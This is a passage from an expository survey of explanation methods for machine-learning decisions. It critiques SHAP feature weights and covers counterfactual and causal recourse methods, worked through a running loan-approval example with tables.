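The same thing happens in the loan model, where income and time in the job each had a Shapley value of −½ for the refusal. With a threshold of 20, the applicant could get the loan by matching either the reference applicant's income of 50 or their 5 years in the job, since either change would raise the score to 24. If the lender raised the threshold to 25, the applicant would have to match both, but the Shapley values would still be −½ each.

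Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this pattern in one of the Lending Club refusals. When they considered only the amount and the income, SHAP gave each a weight of ½, and changing either one reversed the refusal. After they lowered the acceptable risk of default by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change to reverse it, but the weights were still ½ each. They also constructed a rule in which changing A3 alone reverses the decision although its weight is 0. A3 changes the decision from no to yes in two of the six orders and from yes to no in two others, so its effects cancel.

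Adding a weight for the pair would distinguish "and" from "or". The joint effect of A1 and A2 minus their separate effects is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 under "or" and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 under "and". ProxySHAP and similar methods compute such weights, but the extra weights make the explanation longer and harder to read. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who favour counterfactuals, acknowledge that the designers of feature weights did not intend them to explain decisions.

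### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that any complete and linear method can give results as poor as SHAP's. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

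To illustrate the proof, suppose a model's only feature is income. The applicant has an income of 40 and a score of 14, and the reference person has an income of 60 and a score of 30. Completeness requires income to have a weight of 14 − 30 = −16, however the model scores incomes between 40 and 60.

| Income | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Score from model B | 14 | 10 | 30 |

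Earning 5 more helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B. Someone who sees only the −16 can't tell which model the lender uses.

In the general theorem, a user tries to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", from the weights alone. Let p and q be the chances of recognising each behaviour when it is present, in the worst case over all possible models. Then

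p + q ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some reference values lie outside the region in question. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that can bend freely outside that region, as neural networks can. A user who knows that the model is linear is not affected, since dividing debt's SHAP value of +4 by the difference of −2 in debt gives the correct weight of −2.

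A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often real models cause this error, so the experiments matter. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often it occurs on average in a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random value of a. At the input they considered, the weight and the slope had different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. A defender of SHAP can reply that −16 correctly measures how far this applicant's score is from the reference. The mistake is to treat that number as advice about what to change.

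To learn how a change in features affects a model's output, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest making the change and checking the output. In their example, with ten features and a model whose output changes gradually, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect a dependence of a chosen size over 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

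### Weight for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva tested Shapley values against a logical standard. Under this standard, a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the result, whatever values the other features take.

In a retelling of one of their examples, a lender judges employed applicants by income and everyone else by savings. An employed applicant with a low income and large savings is refused. Employment and low income guarantee the refusal, so savings are irrelevant to it. Savings still have a Shapley value of +⅛, because the calculation averages over every order in which the features can be added, and savings raise the average chance of approval when they are added before employment.

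Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules with four yes-or-no features. For 99.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature received some weight for at least one input, and for 61.7% it outranked a relevant one. This outranking affected at most about a tenth of the inputs. In the trees trained on the six public data sets, it affected between 3.1% and 59.4% of the inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extended the proof to rules with any number of features.

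These calculations assume that features are independent and that every combination is equally likely, which is rarely true of loan applicants. The definition of irrelevance is also disputable. If the applicant in the example lost their job, the lender would approve the loan, and only because of the savings. The weight of ⅛ partly reflects such possibilities, but it is misleading for a loan officer who wants to know what guaranteed this refusal.

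*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with ordinary numbers as outputs, which addresses another possible objection, that treating "approve" and "refuse" as 1 and 0 is artificial.

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the first one alone guarantees an output of 1. But its SHAP value is 0, because it raises the average output by ¼ when it is added first and lowers it by ¼ when it is added second. The second feature's SHAP value is ¼.

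Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides. In their corrected score, this quantity is 1 if the features added so far guarantee the result and 0 if they do not. In the table, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0. Irrelevant features always get 0. But for some models with fast exact methods for ordinary SHAP values, computing the corrected score is NP-hard, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist.

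Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore checked the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so a counterexample missing from the sample can distort the score. On ten tabular data sets and one of handwritten digits, they found essentially no correlation between the corrected ranking and SHAP's, although both used the same samples. This is strong evidence that the two rankings disagree, but the experiment did not test which one is more useful to people.

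The correction also leaves the earlier ambiguity, because the scores for both "A1 or A2" and "A1 and A2" are still ½, ½ and 0. It does help with the rule in which A3 had a weight of 0 but could reverse the decision. There, only all three values together guarantee the result, so each feature gets ⅓.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. A surrogate that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, and one that didn't would be wrong in some cases. The loan example supports her argument, because nobody who reads the lender's formula would think that each year in the job adds 5 points.

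For a lender with a few meaningful features, Rudin's argument seems sound unless tests show that the black box predicts clearly better. The usual objection, that readable models predict less accurately, is weaker for loans than for images because loan data are structured and their features are meaningful. A readable model can still be less accurate, as Craven and Shavlik found with a heart-disease tree that was slightly less accurate than the network it imitated.

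Altmeyer and colleagues agree that developers should try readable models first, but they expect that avoiding black boxes altogether would miss opportunities and is probably unrealistic. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that people also need to explain systems already in use, some of which combine several models. They add that even a readable model's decisions can be hard to explain. Their Lending Club model, for example, is a logistic regression, which is fairly readable because it has just one weight per feature. Yet one refusal had 15 different minimal sets of changes that would have reversed it, and an applicant could hardly work these out from a list of 12 weights.

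Rudin's point about fidelity applies to explanations that replace the model with an approximation. A counterfactual method uses the black box itself to search for changes to the input, so its explanations have full fidelity by construction, as Altmeyer and colleagues note.

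## How is a counterfactual explanation found?

Wachter and colleagues expressed the search for a counterfactual as a minimisation problem. Given an input x and a target output y′, they look for the changed input x′ with the smallest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance from the original input. The number λ sets how much a miss counts compared with distance. They suggest measuring the distance as

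d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over all the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of its typical spread: half the people in the data lie within this distance of the median. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in years.

Suppose the spreads among the lender's applicants are 20 for income, 4 for debt and 5 for years in the job. The refused applicant scored 14 and needs 20. The table gives the smallest change in each feature that would raise the score to at least 20.

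| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 46 | 20 | 6 / 20 = 0.30 |
| Debt from 8 to 5 | 20 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |
| Years in job from 1 to 2 | 24 | 1 / 5 = 0.20 |

The smallest change is one more year in the job, even though the first loan surrogate gave that feature a weight of zero. Both explanations are correct, because the surrogate covers only people with under 2 years in the job, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with someone who has reached 2 years and so avoids the deduction of 10.

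The ranking depends on the spreads. Without them, the distances would be 6, 3 and 1, and paying off debt would look easier than earning more. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the search mostly changed the grade average, because its range is small, and for a student with an average of 3.7 it proposed −1.6. With the scaled distance above, the search did not change the grade average but changed the exam score and, for black students, their race.

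Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also keeps the number of changed features low. Suppose the applicant's time in the job is fixed. Each extra point of score then adds 0.05 to the distance if it comes from higher income and 0.125 if it comes from lower debt, so the closest counterfactual changes income alone. With squared distances, the closest counterfactual would have about 5.2 more income and 0.4 less debt, which is harder to explain.

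### Searching with and without gradients

For a neural network, software can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect the quantity being minimised. The software then moves x′ slightly in the direction that lowers this quantity and repeats the process many times. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the network's weights and keeps the inputs fixed.

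Wachter and colleagues raise λ in stages until the output is close enough to the target. If only income can change in the loan model, the minimum is at an income increase of 6 − 1/(40λ). A λ of 0.01 gives an increase of 3.5 and a score of 17.5, while a λ of 1 gives a score of 19.975. The loan is still refused at that score, so in practice the software needs a target slightly above the threshold.

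The squared penalty also treats exceeding the target as an error. Two years in the job give a score of 24, 4 points above the target of 20, so with a large λ the search selects the change in income, even though it is farther from the original input. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) avoids this with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold.

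A gradient search can get stuck at a point that is better than the points around it but worse than one further away. In the loan model, a few more days don't change the score of someone who has been in the job for 1 year, so a search that starts from this applicant raises the income and misses the step at 2 years. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result.

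Decision trees consist entirely of such steps, so their gradients are useless, and an outsider who can only query a model can't compute gradients directly. Altmeyer and colleagues list methods for these cases. Growing Spheres needs only the model's outputs and searches a gradually increasing radius around the original input for inputs that get the other result. It would find no approvals closer than 0.20 to the refused applicant. Feature Tweak uses the internal structure of decision trees to find the smallest change that gets the other result.

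### Six properties of a good counterfactual

A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still be of little use. Researchers commonly judge counterfactuals by these six properties, among others.

| Property | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input gets the wanted result. | Share of counterfactuals that do |
| Proximity | The overall change is small. | Scaled distance from the original |
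| Sparsity | Few features change. | Number or share of changed features |
| Plausibility | The changed input resembles real data. | Likelihood, or distance from real cases |
| Diversity | The counterfactuals in a set differ from one another. | Average distance between pairs |
| Actionability | The person can make the change. | Whether the change respects fixed and one-way features |

Papers define sparsity, diversity and validity differently. *FlowCF* (2026) reports sparsity separately for numerical and categorical features, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses "diversity" for how varied the changed features are within a single counterfactual. If the output is a number such as a price, *CEL* (2026) measures validity by how far the output is from the target.

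Proximity and sparsity can conflict, because a small change to every feature may add up to less than a large change to one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) therefore separates methods that minimise the set of changed features from those that minimise distance. In practice, the two properties often go together. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 data sets and found that the sparser methods also had better proximity.

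Image classifiers show why plausibility matters. Barely visible changes to a photograph's pixels can make a network give it a completely different label. The altered photograph is valid and extremely close to the original, but it is no use to a person as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close.

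Researchers measure plausibility in several ways. *CEL* estimates how likely each combination of feature values is, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses the average distance to the nearest training examples. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, with errors that tend to be larger for unusual inputs.

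Making a counterfactual plausible usually moves it further from the original applicant. If every real applicant had debt equal to a fifth of their income, nobody would have an income of 46 and a debt of 8. With 1 year in the job, the nearest realistic applicant who gets the loan has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, at a distance of 1.00 instead of 0.30. *PAR* (2026) reports the same trade-off between plausibility and proximity across the methods it compared. The comparison on 140 data sets found that plausibility often reduces diversity too, especially when features are strongly related.

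Searching inside a model of the data helps keep counterfactuals realistic. REVISE, another method on Altmeyer and colleagues' list, trains an autoencoder to convert each record into a short code and reconstruct the record from that code. It then searches over the codes instead of the features, so the candidates tend to resemble the training data. Other methods penalize candidates that are far from real cases that got the wanted result, or build the counterfactual from stored cases.

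### Finding several counterfactuals at once

A person who can't follow one suggestion may be able to follow another. Mothilal and colleagues therefore designed DiCE to search for k counterfactuals together. It minimises

average penalty for missing the result + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and its entries are 1 / (1 + distance between the two counterfactuals). The determinant, det(K), is a single number computed from this table. For two counterfactuals it equals

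1 − 1 / (1 + distance)²

which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

By the loan distances above, incomes of 46 and 47 are only 0.05 apart, and the pair has a determinant of 0.09. The table compares two pairs that are more useful, using DiCE's settings of λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

| Pair | Average distance from applicant | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 46; 2 years in job | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
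| Debt of 5; 2 years in job | 0.475 | 0.74 | −0.50 |

The second pair has the lower total, so DiCE would select it even though reducing the debt is the largest of the three changes. A smaller λ₂ would reverse the choice.

After the search, DiCE resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the model still gives the desired prediction. Users can also limit a feature's range or specify which features may change.

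Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on income, bail and credit data, using 500 inputs from each data set. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers requested ten. Methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates as the number requested grew, but their counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs. For one defendant, DiCE's output showed that the model would have granted bail to a white person with otherwise identical data, which is a reason to check the model for racial bias.

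### Enforcing permitted changes

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) makes the permitted changes part of the problem of finding a counterfactual. Its method applies to linear models, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The loan model has this form if a yes-or-no feature, "at least 2 years in the job", replaces the number of years.

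For each feature, the analyst lists the values the person could move to. Age may not change, the number of credit cards must be a whole number, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The software then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each listed value is assigned a 1 if the solution uses it and a 0 if not. The solution must use one value per feature and bring the new score to the threshold at the lowest possible cost.

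The solver returns either the smallest permitted change or a proof that none exists, and in Ustun and colleagues' experiments this took under 0.1 seconds. Suppose the refused applicant can earn at most 3 more, can pay off at most 1 of debt and can't wait another year. The highest possible score is 14 + 3 + 2 = 19, so this applicant has no recourse. A random or gradient search would also find nothing, but that wouldn't prove that no permitted change exists. Ustun and colleagues note that their method may still find changes when applied to a local linear approximation of a nonlinear model, but could no longer prove that none exist.

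To offer alternatives, the software forbids the combination of features it has just used and solves the problem again. In one example, a person would have gotten credit if their latest payment had been $790 instead of nothing, or if they had carried a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one.

A developer can audit a model by running the program for many people. On data about 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained models with increasing pressure to use few features. The error rate hardly changed, but the stricter models left some people without recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Among people who still had recourse, the median person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles instead of 20. A developer could replace the feature with one that records only recent defaults, so that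 a default stops counting after a time.

### Sets of features that reverse a decision

Martens and Provost's minimal sets of words don't involve distance at all. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the definition to any kind of feature by choosing a replacement value for each one, such as the average. Let I be the input, C(I) the decision, and I′(E) the input after replacing the features in a set E. Then E is an explanation if

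C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), and C(I′(S)) = C(I) for every smaller set S within E

The second condition makes the set irreducible, meaning it has no superfluous features. An irreducible set is not always the smallest one. If replacing feature A reverses a decision, {A} is an explanation. If replacing B and C together also reverses it, but replacing only one of them does not, {B, C} is an explanation too.

Suppose the replacement values are again the reference applicant's income of 50, debt of 10 and 5 years in the job. Changing either income or time in the job was enough at a threshold of 20, but a threshold of 25 required changing both. A best-first search, which always continues from the most promising set of changes so far, finds that pair as follows.

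1. With nothing replaced, the score is 14. Replacing one feature gives 24 for income, 24 for time in the job and 10 for debt.
2. The search continues from income, which ties for the highest score. Replacing debt as well gives 20, and replacing time in the job as well gives 34.
3. The pair of income and time in the job now has the highest score, and 34 is enough for a loan. Neither feature is sufficient alone, so the search records the pair as an explanation.
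4. The search goes through the remaining sets, skipping any that contain this pair. None of them reaches 25.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues' search stops after 30 rounds by default, so it can miss some explanations when there are many features. An analyst can also assign a penalty to each change, and the search ranks sets of changes by how much they move the score per unit of penalty. For example, an infinite penalty for changing gender keeps gender out of every explanation.

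These sets identify the features responsible, but are less precise about how far each must change. For example, the replacement value for time in the job is 5 years, although 2 would be enough. The definition also suits some decisions better than others. Martens and Provost explain why a model flagged a page as adult content, but not why it did not flag another. A page usually goes unflagged because it contains none of the countless combinations of words that would have led to a flag.

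### Ranges instead of single values

The closest counterfactual usually lies right at the threshold, so a loan applicant who aims for an income of 46 and reaches 45.9 is refused again. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) instead look for a region in which every point gets the wanted result. If the region is a box, the explanation gives an interval for each feature, and the person can choose any combination of values within those intervals.

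The method alternates between two problems. The master problem is to find the closest centre for the box that passes all the tests so far. The adversarial problem is to find the point in the box that fails by the most, and add it to the tests. Suppose the applicant wants a margin of 5 either way for income and 1 either way for debt, with 1 year in the job.

| Round | Centre of the box | Worst point in the box | Score there |
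|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 46, debt 8 | Income 41, debt 9 | 13 |
| 2 | Income 53, debt 8 | Income 48, debt 9 | 20 |

In the second round even the worst point gets the loan, so the search ends. The lender can tell the applicant that any income from 48 to 58, combined with any debt from 7 to 9, is enough. Adding this margin has increased the centre's distance from the applicant from 0.30 to 0.65.

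Maragno and colleagues proved that the search ends for decision trees, collections of trees and a common type of neural network. Sudden jumps in a tree's output could make the search run forever, so they replace the output with a continuous function that gives the same decisions except exactly at the jumps. The search took under a second for linear models. For collections of 100 boosted trees and the larger of two box sizes, it exceeded its limit of 1,000 seconds for 41 of 60 inputs, though it could still return smaller regions. The method keeps categorical features, such as type of housing, fixed. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues call the two forms point and interval explanations, and tested both with users.

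### How much a true counterfactual reveals

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed input and reading the result. If the lender's model approves an applicant with an income of 46, a debt of 8 and 1 year in the job, the statement "with an income of 46, the applicant would have got the loan" is exactly true of the model. Checking that this is the *closest* counterfactual is much harder, because it requires showing that the model rejects every nearer input. An exact solver can prove this, but a gradient or random search can't.

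The statement is true of one input to the current model. It doesn't account for what else would change in the applicant's life or whether the lender will update the model. It also gives almost no information about other inputs. The same statement would be true if the lender ignored debt and approved everyone with an income of at least 46. Under the actual formula, an applicant whose income reached 46 but whose debt grew to 10 would score 16 and be refused again. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of features that must not change.

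A feature missing from a counterfactual may still affect the decision. In the experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, but those for white students did not include race. A white student could easily have concluded that the network did not use race.

Several counterfactuals together can reveal considerably more than one. To stand in for a reader, Mothilal and colleagues built a simple program that gives each new input the same result as the nearest example. The examples were the original input and at most ten counterfactuals. Near the original input, the program predicted the model's decisions about as accurately as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. People may generalise from examples less consistently than the program.

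## When does a counterfactual give bad advice?

The closest counterfactual for the refused loan applicant has two years in the job instead of one, and a score of 24. Suppose the applicant takes this as advice and waits a year. In that year, living costs exceed the applicant's pay, so the debt rises from 8 to 11. The new score is 40 − 2 × 11 = 18, and the lender refuses the loan again. The counterfactual was true of the model, but it described someone with two years in the job and a debt of 8, and the applicant's debt had risen to 11 by the time they had two years in the job.

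A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, but a real action often changes several at once. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactuals show people which feature values they need to reach, but not how to reach them.

### Predicting the side effects of an action

Karimi and colleagues look for the lowest-effort action rather than the closest input, an approach known as causal recourse. They predict an action's effects with a causal model, a diagram of which features influence one another with an equation for each influence.

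In their example, a bank lends to people whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. However, people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance:

new balance = old balance + 0.3 × new salary − 0.3 × old salary

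A salary of $85,000 therefore brings the balance to $28,000, exactly enough for the loan. Karimi and colleagues measure the size of a change as a share of the feature's range, so saving another $5,000 counts as a change about twice as large as the $10,000 raise.

In the loan model, someone who knew that the debt would grow by 3 could have given the applicant better advice. Waiting a year and either earning 2 more or keeping the debt to 10 would be enough.

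Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual reliably produces the feature values it specifies only if the changed features do not influence any others. Otherwise the person has to keep the other features from changing, and the usual distance measures do not count that effort. The loan applicant, for example, would have had to make a separate effort to keep the debt at 8 for a year.

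Karimi and colleagues also compared advice taken straight from counterfactuals with causal advice on part of a German credit data set, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. The counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort to follow when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938, and his counterfactual changed his age to 38. The causal advice was to apply a year later for $800 less. The causal method was bound to do at least as well in this comparison, because it minimises the same measure of effort that the comparison used, based on equations that Karimi and colleagues had fitted to the data. The percentages show how much more effort the counterfactual advice would take if those equations were right.

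People rarely know the true causal model, as Karimi and colleagues acknowledge. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model, and a method that achieves it with high probability from the causal diagram alone. A lender who ignores causes and passes on counterfactuals as advice is still assuming either that the features do not influence one another or that holding them fixed takes no effort. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that explanations and recommendations require different levels of causal knowledge.

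### When no permitted change works

Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that never change, such as race, from features that people can affect only indirectly. Nobody can set their own credit score, for example, but it may rise when their salary or savings do.

This distinction affects who has recourse. The earlier applicant without recourse could earn at most 3 more, pay off at most 1 of debt and not wait another year. If we treat the features as separate, the best possible score is 19. If each extra thousand of income also lets this applicant pay off a further 0.25 of debt, the best possible score is 20.5 and the applicant has recourse. Side effects can also remove recourse, as they did for the applicant whose debt grew. An audit that counts people without recourse therefore also depends on causal assumptions.

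### Hidden assumptions and the choice of advice

In 2020 Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out several assumptions that people make when they use such explanations as advice. One is that each change to a feature corresponds to a separate action. In their example, which Karimi and colleagues borrow, finding a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. Another loan applicant has an income of 34, a debt of 8 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 18. The closest counterfactual changes the income to 36. The applicant finds a new job that pays 44, but the time in the job drops to zero, so the model deducts 10 points and the score stays at 18.

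Another assumption is that data about other applicants can show how hard a change is. The scaled distance treats raising income by 6 as easier than cutting debt by 3, because incomes vary more than debts among applicants. But a person on a fixed salary who is about to inherit some money would find it easier to cut the debt. The distance also ignores how a change affects the rest of a person's life. Someone could pay off a debt by selling the car they drive to work, and then lose their income.

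Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also pointed out that such advice assumes the model is stable and monotonic. In a monotonic model, going further in the right direction never makes the outcome worse. An applicant who is told "with an income of 46, you would have got the loan" will assume that 50 would also be enough. That is true of the loan model but not of every fitted model.

A decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the lender or its software normally chooses which ones the applicant sees. The lender's interests may differ from the applicant's. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible business in which advertisers bid to appear next to explanations. A job applicant who is told that knowing Python would have led to an interview might also see an advertisement for a course. Greene and colleagues think this income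 could persuade more companies to give consumers explanations, which few do now. They also warn of "spam explanations", to which the provider adds unnecessary features because advertisers will pay more for them. In the loan example, a debt-consolidation company might pay to appear beside "with a debt of 5, you would have got the loan", but hardly anyone would pay to appear beside advice to wait a year. Both statements are true, so checking them against the model would not reveal the bias.

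### Approvals in regions without data

A fitted model gives an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the lender's model follows the usual formula, except that it approves any applicant with an income between 38 and 42, a debt between 7 and 9 and less than a month in the job. The training data contains no such applicants. The refused applicant's closest counterfactual is now having less than a month in the job, at a distance of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for having two years in the job. This counterfactual correctly describes what the model would do, but no borrower's record supports it.

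Thibault Laugel and colleagues called such counterfactuals unjustified in 2019. They define a counterfactual as justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training example that the model correctly gives the same result, and the model gives that result all along the path. Every path out of the small region leads through refusals, because even at the region's most favourable corner, with an income of 42 and a debt of 7, the ordinary formula gives a score of only 18. The counterfactual with two years in the job is justified if, for example, the lender once approved someone with an income of 45, a debt of 8 and 4 years in the job who then repaid.

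An outsider can't apply this test, because it requires training data as well as access to the model. Even if a counterfactual is justified, a person may be unable to make the changes it describes.

### Tests of four algorithms and of language models

A counterfactual can score well on closeness and still give impossible advice. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) compared DiCE, Growing Spheres, the original method of Wachter and colleagues, and Prototype, which steers the search towards typical examples of the wanted class. They ran the algorithms on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, with 20 inputs from each data set and five searches per input. The 2022 version covers five data sets, and a later one in *ACM Computing Surveys* covers 25. The table gives averages for a diabetes data set with eight features.

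| Algorithm | Features changed: tree | Features changed: network | Scaled distance: tree | Scaled distance: network | Searches that found a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 100% for both |
| DiCE | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 100% for both |
| Prototype | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.72 | 2.81 | 60% and 45% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.49 | 6.03 | 60% and 55% |

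Growing Spheres produced the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs. Moreira and colleagues then examined the algorithms' proposals for a 34-year-old woman whom the decision tree had classed as diabetic. Growing Spheres changed her age to 39. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed her age to 81, nearly doubled her body-mass index to 67 and raised her number of pregnancies from 7 to 17. DiCE, which the researchers had set to keep age and pregnancies fixed, reduced her skin-fold thickness from 33 to 9.9.

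Moreira and colleagues rated DiCE best overall because its counterfactuals were plausible, by which they mean that it left fixed features unchanged. This advantage came largely from a list of fixed features that a person had supplied. DiCE's counterfactual is also more useful as an explanation than as advice. Skin thickness correlates with insulin resistance, a possible sign of diabetes, but making the skin fold thinner would not necessarily cure either condition.

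They also concluded that the type of model makes no significant difference to the counterfactuals, but their own figures hardly support this. Growing Spheres changed four times as many features for the neural network as for the tree, and moved the input about six times as far. The finding that a counterfactual can score well on distance and still give absurd advice is much better supported, because one clear example is enough to establish it.

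A user can skip the search and ask a language model how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A tester can check the reply by submitting the changed input to the same model. Harry Mayne and colleagues tested several models this way in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The models' counterfactuals usually changed the answer, but they altered far more of the input than necessary and so revealed little about what had mattered. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models typically changed too little to alter the answer. Newer models may do better, but the check takes only one more query, so testers can run it on every such explanation.

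### When the lender changes the model

Suppose the loan applicant waits a year and keeps the debt at 8. The score is 24, as predicted, but the lender has since raised its threshold to 25 and refuses the loan.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which recommendations failed when the data shifted over time or differed between places. Some failed even when developers retrained a model on the same data, because training can produce a slightly different model each time.

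One remedy is to recommend only changes that would succeed under every model in a set of plausible future models. The table shows what this would require of the loan applicant if the lender might raise its threshold to 25 and might also extend the 10-point deduction to everyone with less than 3 years in the job.

| Recommendation | Distance | Works now | Works at a threshold of 25 | Works if the deduction changes too |
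|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years in job | 0.20 | yes | no | no |
| 2 years in job and income of 41 | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |
| Income of 51 | 0.55 | yes | yes | yes |

Protecting against the higher threshold adds only a little to the distance the applicant must move, but protecting against both changes more than doubles it. The applicant has to move this extra distance even if the lender never changes anything. The protection also depends on guessing the right set of changes, and the lender is in a much better position to do that than the applicant.

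Altmeyer and colleagues include two methods of this kind in their software. The Gravitational method pulls counterfactuals towards real cases that received the desired result, which makes them more plausible and more robust. ClaPROAR is instead meant for situations where the recommendations themselves cause the model to change.

### When many people follow the advice

König and colleagues illustrate this situation with a company that screens applicants for a programming job. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes people better programmers, but GitHub activity is mostly a result of already being a good one, and people can fake it with tools that automatically submit changes every day. If many rejected applicants use such tools, the activity no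 longer indicates skill. The next version of the model ignores it, and the company rejects the applicants who followed the advice.

Something similar could happen with time in the job. Suppose a lender approves groups of applicants in which at least 80% repay. Among people with two years in the job, 90% have repaid, because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. An equal number of refused applicants then follow advice to wait until they have two years in the job. Waiting doesn't make them more reliable, and 60% of them repay. In the lender's new data, the whole group's repayment rate is 75%, so the lender refits its model and refuses everyone in the group, including people who would have been approved without the advice.

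König and colleagues compare three kinds of recommendation, each of which is the cheapest that meets its own condition.

| Method | Condition |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The model accepts the changed input. |
| Causal recourse | The model will probably accept the person after the action and its side effects. |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | The person will probably be qualified after the action. |

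Recourse provably stays valid if, once someone's new features are known, the action they took gives no further information about whether they are qualified. This condition can fail when the action changes an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity. It can also fail when the method uses such an effect to decide what to recommend, even if the recommended action changes something else.

In König and colleagues' experiments, recommendations from counterfactuals and from causal recourse often became invalid after the model was refitted, while improvement-focused ones stayed valid across a wide range of simulated conditions. The researchers therefore advise recommending only actions that change the causes of being qualified. This requires more knowledge than ordinary causal recourse, because the lender has to know what makes people repay as well as how the features influence one another.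 Becoming qualified may also take more effort than satisfying the model. The analysis assumes that the lender refits its model as well as possible and keeps the same threshold, so the recommendations can still fail if the lender becomes stricter.

### Can recourse make decisions worse?

A person who gets a loan through recourse and then defaults may be worse off than before. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, asked whether offering recourse raises or lowers a model's error rate over the whole population. They considered two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as others with those features. In the defiant case, their features change but their chance of repaying stays the same. This can happen even when a person follows the advice in good faith, because the changes may not make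 them more able to repay.

Suppose a lender refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying. About 10 of these refusals are mistakes. Everyone then makes the smallest change that gets them a loan, which takes them exactly to the threshold, where an accurate model considers repayment and default equally likely. In the compliant case, 50 of the 100 repay and 50 default, so the lender makes 50 mistakes instead of 10. In the defiant case, 90 default. If r is the share of all applicants who take recourse and p is their original chance of repaying, the error rate rises by

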